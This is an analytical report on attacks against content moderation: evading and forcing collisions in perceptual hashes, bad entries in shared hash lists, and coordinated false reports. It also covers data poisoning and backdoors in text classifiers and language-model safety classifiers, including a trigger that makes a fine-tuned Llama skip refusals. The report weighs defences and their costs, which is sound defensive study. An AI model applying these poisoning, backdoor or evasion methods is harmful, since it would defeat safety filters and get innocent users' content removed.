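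By contrast, *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that the same systems, PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash, resisted black-box attacks well, partly because of random variation in the fingerprints. How much the attacker knows about the system explains much of the disagreement. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested eight systems that use neural networks. With full knowledge, attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time on average. Without access to the model's internals, they succeeded 20.6% of the time, and the rate for individual systems ranged from zero to 73.1%.

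The experiment by Jain and colleagues assumes an attacker who can calculate fingerprints at will. That is realistic when the software runs on the user's own phone, but ordinary users of a social network get much less feedback. Still, keeping the software secret is a weak protection, since PDQ is public, code for PhotoDNA has leaked and researchers have extracted NeuralHash from Apple devices. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) also warns that a change that fools one fingerprinting method will probably fool many others.

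These laboratory results do not show how often altered copies survive on a live platform, where other checks may still catch them. For example, a classifier may easily recognize a banned product in a new photo, but an altered copy of a fact-checked post may contain nothing that looks like a violation.

Copies can also escape when nobody is trying to evade the filter. Steinebach found that PhotoDNA handled compression well, which most services apply to images, but handled cropping much less well. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel searched 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces for pairs that looked the same to a person. With a limit of 150, near the strict end of what researchers have recommended, PhotoDNA missed 24.1% of these pairs. Some pairs were separate photos with very similar poses, so the miss rate for true copies may be lower.

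### Innocent files that match

An attacker can also alter a harmless image so that its fingerprint matches one on a list of banned material. Struppek and colleagues used 20,580 photos of dogs as a stand-in for such a list. They gave 90.8% of 10,000 unrelated images exactly the same NeuralHash fingerprint as one of the dog photos. The altered images had an average similarity of 0.96 to the originals, though some had visible patches of color. Deryck and colleagues have since reported near-certain success in forcing matches on PhotoDNA as well.

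Someone could use such images to get other people's accounts penalized, for example by spreading an altered meme that others innocently repost. Large numbers of false matches could also overwhelm the reviewers. The attacker needs a fingerprint from a platform's list. Platforms keep these lists private, but anyone with a copy of a removed image and the right software can calculate its fingerprint.

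Some innocent images match without any manipulation, and the chance depends on what they show. If NeuralHash's 96-bit fingerprints were random, someone would have to process about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) pictures before two unrelated ones were likely to match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found a matching pair after about 70,000 face photos, because faces resemble one another and their fingerprints use only part of the available range. They found no false matches among 202,599 pictures without people.

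For PhotoDNA, the same researchers found one false match among the face photos at a limit of 150 and 32 false matches at a limit of 175. Raising the limit to 175 reduced missed pairs only from 24.1% to 17.8%. They estimate that in a collection of 100 million face photos, 0.51% would falsely match another photo at a limit of 150 and 16.1% at a limit of 175.

Those percentages come from comparing every photo with every other photo, whereas a platform compares uploads with a list. Under the same model, a list of 200,000 face photos would falsely match about one in 100,000 uploaded face photos at the stricter limit and one in 3,000 at the looser one. The one-in-100,000 estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single observed false match. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could not test real abuse material, and they acknowledge that error rates for it may be somewhat lower.

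Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's results are hard to reconcile with the European Commission's 2023 statement to the EU's Parliament and Council that PhotoDNA wrongly matches no more than one image in 50 billion. They traced that figure to a 2019 report by Farid that does not explain how he arrived at it. They state that their PhotoDNA results hold for the version currently in use, and Apple reproduced all of their NeuralHash results.

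### Wrong entries in shared lists

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating a man. Sixteen months later Meta removed it because it matched an entry in one of the company's lists of known material, called Media Matching Service banks. The cartoon broke no rules, and a reviewer had added it to the bank by mistake. According to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the entry led to mass removals of the cartoon. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta kept the entry until the Board took up the case.

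The matching software worked correctly here, and there is no sign of an attacker. The damage came from turning one person's mistake into a rule that the software kept applying. The company can also apply a bank to posts already online, as Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* explains, so a new entry can affect old posts. A successful appeal restores one post but does not necessarily correct the entry.

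In January 2022, Google Drive restricted a university teacher's file that contained only the number 1, with no option to appeal, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Drive Flags Text Files With “1” or “0” As Copyright Infringements*. The likely cause is a bad list entry or a matching error, but this is unconfirmed.

Both errors occurred within one company, but shared lists can spread such errors to others. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company adds fingerprints of newly found abuse images to its own list and to the one run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organization that supplies technology companies. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, distributes its PhotoDNA fingerprints both through NCMEC and directly to its members, according to IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse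 imagery*. For terrorist material, companies share a list through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). It held 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025).

Suppose a reviewer at one company wrongly lists a news photo as terrorist propaganda. The company shares the photo's fingerprint, and three others import it. If 500 people have posted the photo on each of the four platforms and all four remove matches automatically, that one decision takes down 2,000 valid posts. After the first company corrects its list, the other three keep removing the photo until they receive the correction. Outsiders can rarely trace such an error to its source. The digital rights group CDT (2022) noted that it was unclear whether Meta kept its own fingerprint banks separate from GIFCT's list.

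*Bugs in our Pockets* names deliberate poisoning of a list as a further risk. An attacker might mislead or bribe a reviewer, or take over the account of an organization that contributes entries. The cases above are evidence that bad entries do harm, but not that anyone has planted one.

### Defences and their costs

Platforms can respond to altered copies by loosening the limit on how closely an image must match known material, but this also flags more harmless images. In 2022, researchers at Imperial College London estimated how many, using the winning model from a Facebook image-matching contest and a list of one million images. If WhatsApp had scanned the 4.5 billion images its users sent each day, a strict limit with a 1% false positive rate would have flagged almost 45 million harmless ones. Checking them would require 45,000 reviewers, if each could check 1,000 images a day. Looser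 limits with false positive rates of 10% and 20% would have flagged about 450 million and 900 million. An evasion attack still succeeded on all 100 test images at all three limits, although it had to alter the images more at the looser ones.

A platform can calculate several different fingerprints for each file. Suppose that two fingerprints each miss 20% of copies and wrongly match 0.1% of innocent files, and that their errors are unrelated. If a match on either is enough, the filter misses only 4% of copies but wrongly matches 0.2% of innocent files. If both must match, the filter wrongly matches only one innocent file in a million but misses 36% of copies. In practice the errors overlap, because changes that fool one fingerprint often fool another. A platform can also add known altered copies to its list, but Jain and colleagues designed their attack to produce many different versions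 of an image, so that listing some of them would not catch the rest.

Storing several types of fingerprint for each video also helps when companies share lists of videos. Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* explains that companies use different types, and that databases cannot automatically convert one into another. In 2022 this industry group began a project with NCMEC, Meta and Google to address this problem. Storing several types lets more companies find a video, but a wrong entry can then affect more of them too.

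Sun and colleagues tested a defence that leaves the fingerprint software unchanged. The filter compares two images many times, adding random noise to both, and takes the most common result. This step alone reduced the success rate of fully informed attackers from 98.6% to 43.8%, but hardly affected attackers who knew less. The platform also makes small changes to each image before publishing it, which makes later copies harder to disguise. Together, the two steps cut the success rate to 11.8% for fully informed attackers and 1.3% for the others.

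The second step works only if the platform can alter an image before the attacker gets it. It cannot help with abuse images or terrorist videos that already circulate elsewhere, so the 43.8% is the better guide for those. One of the eight systems matched every pair of unrelated images in the test, with or without the defence, so its perfect resistance to evasion is meaningless. Leaving it out raises the final averages slightly, to 13.5% and 1.5%. The defence requires extra computing, and for some systems it visibly changed the texture of images. It also made one system miss 23.6% of copies with ordinary edits, up from 0.5%.

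A person can review a file before it enters the list or review a match before the platform acts on it. A check at entry would probably have kept the Colombian cartoon off the list if a second reviewer had disagreed with the first. But it cannot prevent false matches, since a correctly listed image may share its fingerprint with a harmless one. Only someone who looks at the uploaded file can catch those.

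IWF's *All-time hash data* describes how staff grade every image and a separate team reviews the grades. Some organizations require three people to agree. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, had three Dutch police experts review 2,031 images and videos, and found that adding the third reviewer revealed disagreement in 8% of cases. Agreement was higher when reviewers could see earlier votes, though they may have followed their colleagues. Experts they interviewed valued the third check but said it took time and was emotionally taxing. Slower checks also leave more harmful material off the list.

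Audits can find errors that earlier checks missed. Concentrix (2024), a company that provides moderation services, examined all 538,922 images and videos on NCMEC's list. Nine moderators reviewed every item twice in just under eight weeks. They found 59 exceptions, roughly one in 9,000, and NCMEC removed these within five business days. Fifty did not meet the legal definition of child pornography, and the rest were drawings, damaged videos or unclear cases. The audit did not examine the removals that the entries had caused. The error rate may be higher for terrorism lists, where the same clip can be propaganda in one post and news in another. A GIFCT working group has reviewed the accuracy and transparency of GIFCT's list, and GIFCT promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to carry out the group's recommendations during 2025.

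Using appeals to correct wrong entries takes less work. In its reply to the Oversight Board (last updated in June 2023), Meta described an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals until someone reviews it again. Staff can then move the image to an "ignore" bank so that the filter stops removing it. This rule would have caught the mistaken entry for the Colombian cartoon early, but only some of Meta's teams used it at the time. It also works only if people appeal. The Board asked Meta to publish how often each type of bank contains wrong entries. Meta declined, arguing that the figures would be misleading without context about its other checks.

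## Corrupting the data a filter learns from

Poisoning takes advantage of the way a classifier applies what it learned from its training data to anything similar. A wrong label in that data can therefore affect many more posts than a wrong entry in a list of known images, which leads only to the removal of copies of one image.

Outsiders can get misleading examples into the data because platforms sample uploads for training and learn from users' reports, votes and appeals. A platform may also build its filter on a model that someone else trained. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses "model poisoning" for attacks in which the victim receives a model that the attacker has already corrupted. In data poisoning, the victim trains its own model on corrupted data.

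### What attackers try to achieve

The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) sorts poisoning attacks by goal. An indiscriminate attack aims to cause as many errors as possible on ordinary content. A spammer might want this because people turn off a filter that keeps hiding their real mail. A targeted attack changes the filter's decision on a few chosen items and leaves the rest alone. A backdoor attack takes effect only when the content contains a trigger, such as a rare word or a pattern in an image. All of these can cause missed violations or wrong removals, depending on which label the attacker favors.

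The attacker's control over labels matters as much as the goal. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples carry false labels, so a person who checks the data may notice them. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, which suits an ordinary user who can upload any post but cannot decide how the platform's staff will label it. For example, to get hateful posts containing a certain phrase past a filter, the attacker could upload many harmless posts with the same phrase and let the staff correctly label them harmless.

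*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), an early demonstration on images, reports that adding a single altered but correctly labeled picture to the training data could change a classifier's decision on one chosen test picture. One picture was enough when the victim adapted an existing network to a new task, a common shortcut called transfer learning. When the victim trained the whole network, the attack took about 50. An attacker could leave the pictures on the web for a data collector to find, without breaking into anything.

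### How 100 posts can change the meaning of a word

Suppose a platform trains a filter on 1,000 abusive and 9,000 harmless posts. A neutral word, such as the name of a neighborhood, appears in 1% of each group. An attacker then adds 100 posts to the training data, all containing the word and labeled "abusive". These posts make up about 1% of the new total.

| Training data | Abusive posts with the word | Harmless posts with the word | Chance that a post with the word is abusive |
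|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| After the attack | 110 of 1,100 | 90 of 9,000 | 110 / 200 = 55% |

A naive Bayes filter, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, works with such counts. It treats each word as separate evidence and multiplies the results:

odds of abuse = (abusive posts / harmless posts) × (share of abusive posts with the word / share of harmless posts with the word) × (the same ratio for the next word) × …

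Before the attack, the word's ratio is 1% / 1% = 1, so it has no effect on the odds. Afterwards, the ratio is 10% / 1% = 10. The odds for a post with this word and no other evidence become (1,100 / 9,000) × 10 ≈ 1.22, which corresponds to the 55% probability in the table.

If the platform automatically removes only posts that score above 90%, a post that scores 55% might go to a human reviewer, who would probably leave it up. But the attacker can put a second neutral word into the same 100 posts. A new post containing both words then has odds of about 12.2 to 1, or a score of 92%, and the filter removes it. People who happen to use both words, such as residents discussing their neighborhood, lose their posts.

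### Early experiments on spam filters

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tried this kind of attack on SpamBayes, a free email filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

score(w) = s / (s + h)

Here s is the share of spam emails in the training data that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate emails that do. Using shares instead of counts corrects for the different sizes of the two groups. With the counts from the example above, the neutral word's score would rise from 0.5 to 0.91. SpamBayes then moves the scores of words that are rare in the training data toward a neutral value and combines the scores of the most informative words into one for the whole message. By default, it classifies messages above 0.9 as spam,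 those up to 0.15 as legitimate and the rest as "unsure".

The researchers assumed that the attacker could send emails that the victim would use for training, always with the correct label "spam". In their "dictionary attack", these emails contained tens of thousands of ordinary words, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam. The more effective version used 90,000 words common in online discussion groups, including slang and misspellings. SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail after 101 such emails were added to a training set of 10,000.

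The attacker controlled 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the text. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other emails combined. A simple limit on message length would have stopped this version of the attack, but Nelson and colleagues expected attackers to adapt.

A "focused attack" targets a single expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. In a test on only 20 target emails, with 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000, correctly guessing 30% of the words was enough to change the classification of 60% of the targets.

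SpamBayes was much simpler than today's filters, and scattered false labels seem to do less damage to newer models. *SpamDam* (2024) describes a text-message spam filter that is based on the language model BERT and learns from spam reports people post on social networks. Its developers simulated an attacker who reported random harmless messages as spam. At what they considered realistic rates, recall fell by at most 1.60%, and precision and the false positive rate hardly changed. Random messages have little in common, so the model finds no consistent pattern in the false labels. The developers also considered an attacker who adds the same pattern to many harmless messages before reporting them, so that the filter will block later valid messages that contain it.

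### Attacks on abuse classifiers

A poisoner may want a filter to treat one group of people worse than others. *FABLE*, a 2025 conference paper by Liang, Cheng and colleagues, describes a hypothetical social network that plants a spy in a rival company to sabotage its moderation. The method picks a random share of the harmless training posts linked to a minority group, inserts a trigger word into each, changes the label to "abusive" and puts the posts back into the training data. The attacker needs access to that data, so they have much more power than an ordinary user.

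The researchers used 16,672 Jigsaw comments labeled for toxicity and linked to Black or white people, and 6,883 tweets labeled for sexism and linked to men or women. They attacked BERT, HateBERT (a version adapted to abusive language), and a BERT model with a bias correction. The table gives two gaps between the groups in percentage points. The flagging gap is the difference in the share of posts the filter flags as abusive, and the recall gap is the difference in the share of truly abusive posts it catches. Each cell shows the value before and after the attack.

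| Data and model | Accuracy | Flagging gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, BERT | 73.6% → 65.2% | 1.5 → 2.0 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Jigsaw, HateBERT | 75.9% → 66.0% | 1.7 → 2.5 | 1.9 → 2.7 |
| Jigsaw, BERT with bias correction | 72.7% → 64.9% | 1.1 → 10.3 | 1.5 → 11.9 |
| Sexist tweets, BERT | 89.0% → 83.8% | 6.6 → 8.3 | 11.5 → 19.5 |
| Sexist tweets, HateBERT | 89.6% → 83.9% | 7.3 → 12.7 | 12.9 → 15.5 |
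| Sexist tweets, BERT with bias correction | 87.3% → 75.2% | 10.8 → 19.2 | 10.1 → 16.5 |

On Jigsaw, the model with the bias correction had the smallest gaps before the attack and by far the largest afterwards. However, the Jigsaw filters were already weak before the attack. Since 27.4% of the comments were toxic, a filter that labelled every comment non-toxic would have been right 72.6% of the time. The tweets are a better test, and the attack widened every gap on them.

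The choice of posts to corrupt made a large difference. In a separate comparison on Jigsaw, relabeling the minority group's harmless posts as abusive produced a recall gap of 16 points, and relabeling the majority's abusive posts as harmless produced a gap of 10 points. The other two combinations of group and label produced gaps of about 4 points. The first two gaps were larger because those changes make the two groups look more different in the training data.

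Neither measure shows how many more valid posts the filter would remove from the minority group. Both are absolute differences, so they do not show which group the filter flagged more often. Liang and colleagues conclude that the attack is hard to detect, but they did not test any detection method. A platform would also probably notice a 5 to 12 point fall in accuracy.

Targeted attacks can be much less conspicuous. In *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025) tried to make a classifier miss particular misogynistic comments. They searched the existing training data for "opponents", examples that push the model away from the correct answer on the chosen comment, and added copies or paraphrases of them. The attacker needs no trigger or strange-looking text. On two datasets, a small share of poisoned examples could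 be enough to flip the decision, while performance on other comments barely changed. The attack also carried over to other models.

*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) studies backdoors that use only correct labels. Such backdoors are hard to plant because a post's ordinary words already explain its label, so training does little to link the trigger to the label. The researchers therefore put the trigger into the posts that were hardest for a substitute model to classify correctly. They measured the attack success rate on test posts whose correct label was not the one the attacker wanted, and "clean accuracy" on posts without the trigger.

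The researchers poisoned 2% of the training data, or about 154 posts in their hate speech dataset. Their method of choosing which examples to poison raised the attack's average success rate from 42% to 68% across 48 combinations of models, datasets and trigger types. BERT's accuracy on text without triggers changed by at most two or three percentage points, and often by less than one.

Selecting which posts to poison probably helps less than it appears to. With a fixed sentence as the trigger, the attack's success rate against BERT on hate speech rose from 0% with randomly chosen posts to 100% with selected ones. But random selection already achieved 100% against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The BERT model with the 0% result had a clean accuracy of exactly 86.0%, as did 13 of the 16 results for another model, RoBERTa. These models had probably failed to learn the task and gave every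 post the same label. The experiments still show that correctly labeled posts can plant a backdoor, but the success rate varies widely between models and triggers. When the trigger was a distinctive writing style, success on hate speech rose from zero to about 60% as the poisoned share grew from 0.5% to 10%.

Some researchers use "backdoor" more loosely. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) applies the term to an attack on FalconsAI, a classifier for nude images, that requires no access to the training data or the model's parameters. The weakness it exploits must already have been in the model, so the attack is evasion in the terms used here.

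### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

Most of these experiments report the poisoned share of the data. If success depended on this share, large datasets would be harder to poison, because 1% of a billion examples is ten million. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, each containing a trigger phrase followed by meaningless text. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

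The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In a second experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

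The word-count filter helps explain how this is possible. In a dataset ten times larger, the neighborhood's name would appear in 100 abusive and 900 harmless posts. The attacker's 100 posts would then raise the estimated chance of abuse only to 200 / 1,100, or 18%, because the honest examples outnumber them. But if the attacker invents a word that appears in no honest posts, every post containing it is labeled abusive, however large the dataset is. Souly and colleagues add that larger models tend to learn more from each example, which may offset the larger amount of clean text.

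Their main experiments do not show whether the same is true of content filters, because producing gibberish or German is very different from deciding to remove a post. Their tests of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, are more relevant. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A platform that fine-tunes a language model as a moderator uses much the same procedure, often with data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

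*Rapid Poison* (2026) provides direct evidence that backdoors also work in safety classifiers. It attacked a classifier that protects a language model from harmful requests and is quickly retrained on new attacks. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the classifier missed 87% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Because the result comes from one dataset size, it does not show whether the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. A direct test would have to enlarge a moderation classifier's training set while keeping the number of poisoned posts fixed.

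The finding probably applies to backdoors with rare triggers in filters based on language models. It is much less likely to apply to attacks that try to lower overall accuracy or make the filter treat a common word as a sign of abuse, because correctly labeled examples counteract the false ones.

Getting 250 examples into a platform's training data may also take far more than 250 posts. If a platform samples one upload in 10,000 for training, an attacker would need about 2.5 million uploads. But platforms do not sample evenly. Meta trains on every reviewer's decision, so attackers could get more examples in by making posts likely to reach a reviewer.

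### False "not spam" votes at Gmail and elsewhere

The best-known poisoning attempts on a live service targeted Gmail. According to *The War Against Spam*, an early account by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, Gmail gave each sender's internet address and domain a reputation score based partly on users' "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" clicks. It immediately labeled mail from senders with very low scores as spam. The clicks also supplied examples from which software learned new filtering rules. A false "Not Spam" click could therefore help a spammer quickly by raising the reputation score and more slowly by influencing the rules.

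Honest users click too rarely to outweigh the false clicks. Many never use the buttons, and many rarely open their spam folder. Suppose a new kind of spam reaches 10,000 people and 200 report it. A system that counted the other 9,800 as satisfied would learn to treat the message as legitimate, even with no attacker involved. Taylor and colleagues used several rules of thumb to avoid this mistake when they selected training messages.

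By 2018 Gmail combined a reputation system with several classifiers. That May, Bursztein wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google had seen at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He calls the technique model skewing, because the spammers want to shift the boundary between good and bad mail in their favor. Their false reports add spam to the filter's examples of legitimate mail, so it begins to treat words and senders typical of spam as legitimate.

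Bursztein does not say how many false reports the groups sent or whether more spam reached users as a result. His account is good evidence that spammers tried to poison a live filter, but it does not show that they succeeded.

An older study, *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011), examined four months of votes at a large, unnamed webmail provider. Spammers had taken over users' accounts and were using bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. These votes made the filter treat the messages as legitimate, so the spammers' internet addresses could keep sending for longer. The researchers grouped accounts by voting behavior and identified 1.1 million that might have been compromised. They put the method's false positive rate at 0.17%, or 170,000 wrongly suspected accounts for every 100 million honest ones.

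Beyond these two cases, there is very little public evidence of poisoning attacks on the content filters of large platforms. Both cases concern email, and in both, attackers tried to get spam delivered rather than to block valid messages. There appears to be no comparable account for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube or X. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* states that people already carry out poisoning in practice, but this does not establish that they do so against social media filters. A long review of data poisoning by INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, included four prominent cases, which involve Microsoft's chatbot Tay, datasets collected from the web, the pro-Russian Pravda network and a medical study. None of the four involves a platform's filter.

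The lack of cases does not prove that such attacks are rare, because platforms have little reason to publicize them and a filter that learned from bad data makes mistakes that look like ordinary ones. On the other hand, attackers have easier options. Disguised posts and false reports that directly trigger a removal can work immediately, whereas a poisoner has to wait for retraining and may never learn whether the bad examples had any effect.

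### Why overall accuracy can hide the damage

In the earlier example, a platform has a million posts, 1% of which break the rules, and its filter wrongly removes 1% of valid posts. Suppose a poisoning attack raises that rate to 40% for one group of users and changes nothing for anyone else. If the group writes 5% of all posts, it has 49,500 valid ones. The filter removed 495 of them before the attack and removes 19,800 after it. These roughly 19,300 extra errors lower overall accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a group that writes 0.5% of posts.

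| Measure | Before the attack | Group writes 5% of posts | Group writes 0.5% of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong removals | 9,900 | 29,205 | 11,830 |
| All removals | 18,900 | 38,205 | 20,830 |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| Precision | 48% | 24% | 43% |

Accuracy barely reflects the damage because nearly all of the million decisions concern other people's posts. For the larger group, other figures show the damage more clearly, since removals double and precision halves. Members of the smaller group lose two-fifths of their valid posts, but total removals rise by only about 10%, which the platform might attribute to a busy news week. Only a separate error rate for that group would make the problem obvious.

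A backdoor is even harder to find this way, because the filter makes almost the same decisions as a clean one until somebody uses the trigger, and every average looks normal. The averages also look normal after an attack on a few chosen posts, such as the one by Enneifer and colleagues.

### Defences

Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or internet addresses supply a large part of the training data. If 100,000 honest users each vote on one message and 500 fake accounts cast 200 votes each, half of all votes are false. If the platform counts at most five votes per account, the false share falls to about 2.4%. The platform could also give each further vote from the same account less weight. If the second vote counts half, the third a third and so on, 200 votes from one account count as about six.

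Such a cap discards few honest votes because most users contribute very few labels, as Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, including researchers at Yahoo, observed in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009). But an attacker can respond with more accounts. In the example, 20,000 fake accounts would bring the false share back to half despite the cap. Ramachandran and colleagues found 1.1 million suspicious accounts at a single provider, so the platform also needs a way to detect fake or stolen accounts.

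A platform can also compare each new filter with the old one before putting it into use. In a "dark launch", both filters process the same live traffic, but only the old one's decisions take effect. In the example with the larger group, the two would disagree on 1.9% of all posts but on 39% of the group's posts, so the platform should break the comparison down by language, topic and type of user. A patient attacker could still raise the group's rate of wrong removals by one percentage point with each retraining, which would change only about 500 decisions in a million each time. Comparing the new filter with a version from several months earlier would reveal the trend, although some differences would come from new slang or new rules.

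Bursztein also advises keeping a fixed test set, which he calls a golden dataset, of known attacks and normal content. A new filter has to classify these examples correctly before the platform uses it. If the set included 500 valid posts from the affected group, wrong removals among them would rise from about 5 to about 200. The maintainers have to choose and label the examples independently of user feedback, or the attacker could corrupt the test along with the training data. They also have to think of the right groups in advance, and they cannot include a trigger they do not know about.

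Some defences examine the training examples. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each new email, rejecting it if it caused many additional errors. This rejected every dictionary attack email and none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack because the damage would only appear on a future email that was not in the test. Retraining for every example would also take far too much computation for a large model. Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting SpamBayes's thresholds to the shifted scores. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure" even when attack emails made up only 1% of the data.

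*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists other defenses, including some that favor reliable examples during training and some that look for signs of poisoning in the finished model or its inputs. Checking a finished model generally requires full access to it and a small set of clean data. A platform has this access to its own filter, but not to a commercial service that it rents. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, includes models with a backdoor that makes them label harmful messages as safe, so developers can now test detectors on a problem close to content moderation.

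Further training on clean data may also weaken a backdoor. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the language-switching trigger slowly lost its effect this way, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. A platform that reuses its old examples whenever it retrains would not get this benefit, because the poisoned examples would still be in the training data.

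These checks take time, but filters have to learn quickly. Taylor and colleagues noted that the content and sources of a spam campaign can change by the hour, so a filter has to adapt to a few new examples. This also lets a few false examples change the filter, as *Rapid Poison* illustrates. As a compromise, a platform can use new reports to send similar posts to human reviewers at once, but keep those reports out of the training data until it has checked who sent them.

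## Using false reports and stolen accounts to get valid content removed

Keeping unchecked reports out of the training data protects the filter but not the people they accuse, because a platform can act on a report long before it retrains the filter. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) distinguishes between "poison reports", which make a platform worse at telling true reports from false ones, and weaponized reports, which people use to hurt a specific person. The paper gives the example of swatting, in which a caller invents a serious crime, such as a bomb threat, so that emergency services confront the victim.

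An attacker can get valid content removed without changing the classifier or its threshold, by giving the platform false information about whether a post breaks a rule, who owns the material in it, or who published it. Bursztein lists revenge, competition and covering one's tracks among the motives, and expects people to abuse any feedback that can lead to a penalty. In 2017, for example, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores.

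### Coordinated false reports

When someone reports a post, the platform typically receives a link to the post, the rule the reporter picked from a menu and the name of the reporting account. It receives no proof that the post broke the rule. The report mainly triggers a check, by software or a person, that might otherwise never have happened.

Platforms rely on user reports because most of them are honest. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) examined Yahoo Answers, where human inspectors verified reports. Users who were reported often also had many reports confirmed, so people generally did not misuse the button, even though Yahoo did not penalize false reports. But a small organized group can easily go unnoticed in a site-wide pattern.

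The best evidence of groups that coordinate false reports comes from Meta, which can see who files each report. It began developing a policy against this practice, which it calls "mass reporting", in early 2021. That December, Meta (2021) announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. The network's members mostly used real and duplicate accounts.

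Meta removed a Russian network that had reported people in Ukraine and Russia for made-up violations (Nimmo and Agranovich, *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022*). The network had about 200 accounts and organized mainly in a cooking-themed Facebook group with some 50 members (Euronews, 2022). In Bolivia, people linked to the government and the ruling party combined false reports with covert propaganda to silence the opposition (Nimmo and Gleicher, 2023, *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022*).

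A larger network in Indonesia had about 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages. *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) describes how the network's members falsely reported people, mainly Wahhabi Muslims, for hate speech, terrorism, bullying and impersonation. Some members set up fake accounts in a real person's name and used them to report that person as the impostor. The platform then had to work out which of the two similar accounts was genuine. Members replaced letters with numbers when they discussed their targets to avoid detection.

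Meta's reports are strong evidence that groups tried to get valid content removed, but the description of the Indonesian network doesn't include the number of successful removals. A case at Twitter is better evidence of success. On 30 November 2021, Twitter began letting people request the removal of photos and videos of themselves that others had posted without permission. Good Morning America reported that the policy had exceptions for public events, journalism and material in the public interest. Reviewers have to judge who is in a picture, whether that person agreed to its publication and whether an exception applies.

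Within days, far-right activists were using the policy against journalists who covered extremism. According to The Hill's *Twitter says it mistakenly suspended accounts after ‘coordinated and malicious reports’*, Twitter admitted that it had received a large number of "coordinated and malicious reports", that its staff had made several errors and that it had wrongly suspended accounts. Platforms rarely confirm both an attack of this kind and the damage it caused.

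### Takedowns for hire

Some people sell this kind of attack. In early 2021 the research group AlgorithmWatch published an investigation by Kayser-Bril, *The Insta-mafia*, which followed two groups. One consisted of a few dozen teenagers, mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who used false reports to steal Instagram accounts. They used scripts to report an account hundreds of times, usually for spam, impersonation or self-harm. A 16-year-old member said that after an account was suspended, he would pose as its owner, get Instagram to hand it over and sell it for $20 to $50.

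The other group, based in Pakistan, sold a $10 browser extension for reporting Facebook users and regularly updated a list of targets. Kayser-Bril counted about 400 targets in forty countries, including Ahmadi Muslims, atheists, feminists, journalists and advocates of gay and transgender rights.

Kayser-Bril examined the tools and monitored the first group's chat. A Dutch teenager's username appeared there, and her account, with more than 20,000 followers, disappeared soon afterwards. This makes an attack likely, but Facebook did not confirm why it had removed the account. The evidence that the Pakistani group succeeded is weaker. A man in Belfast whose name was on its list did not know whether the group had ever reported him.

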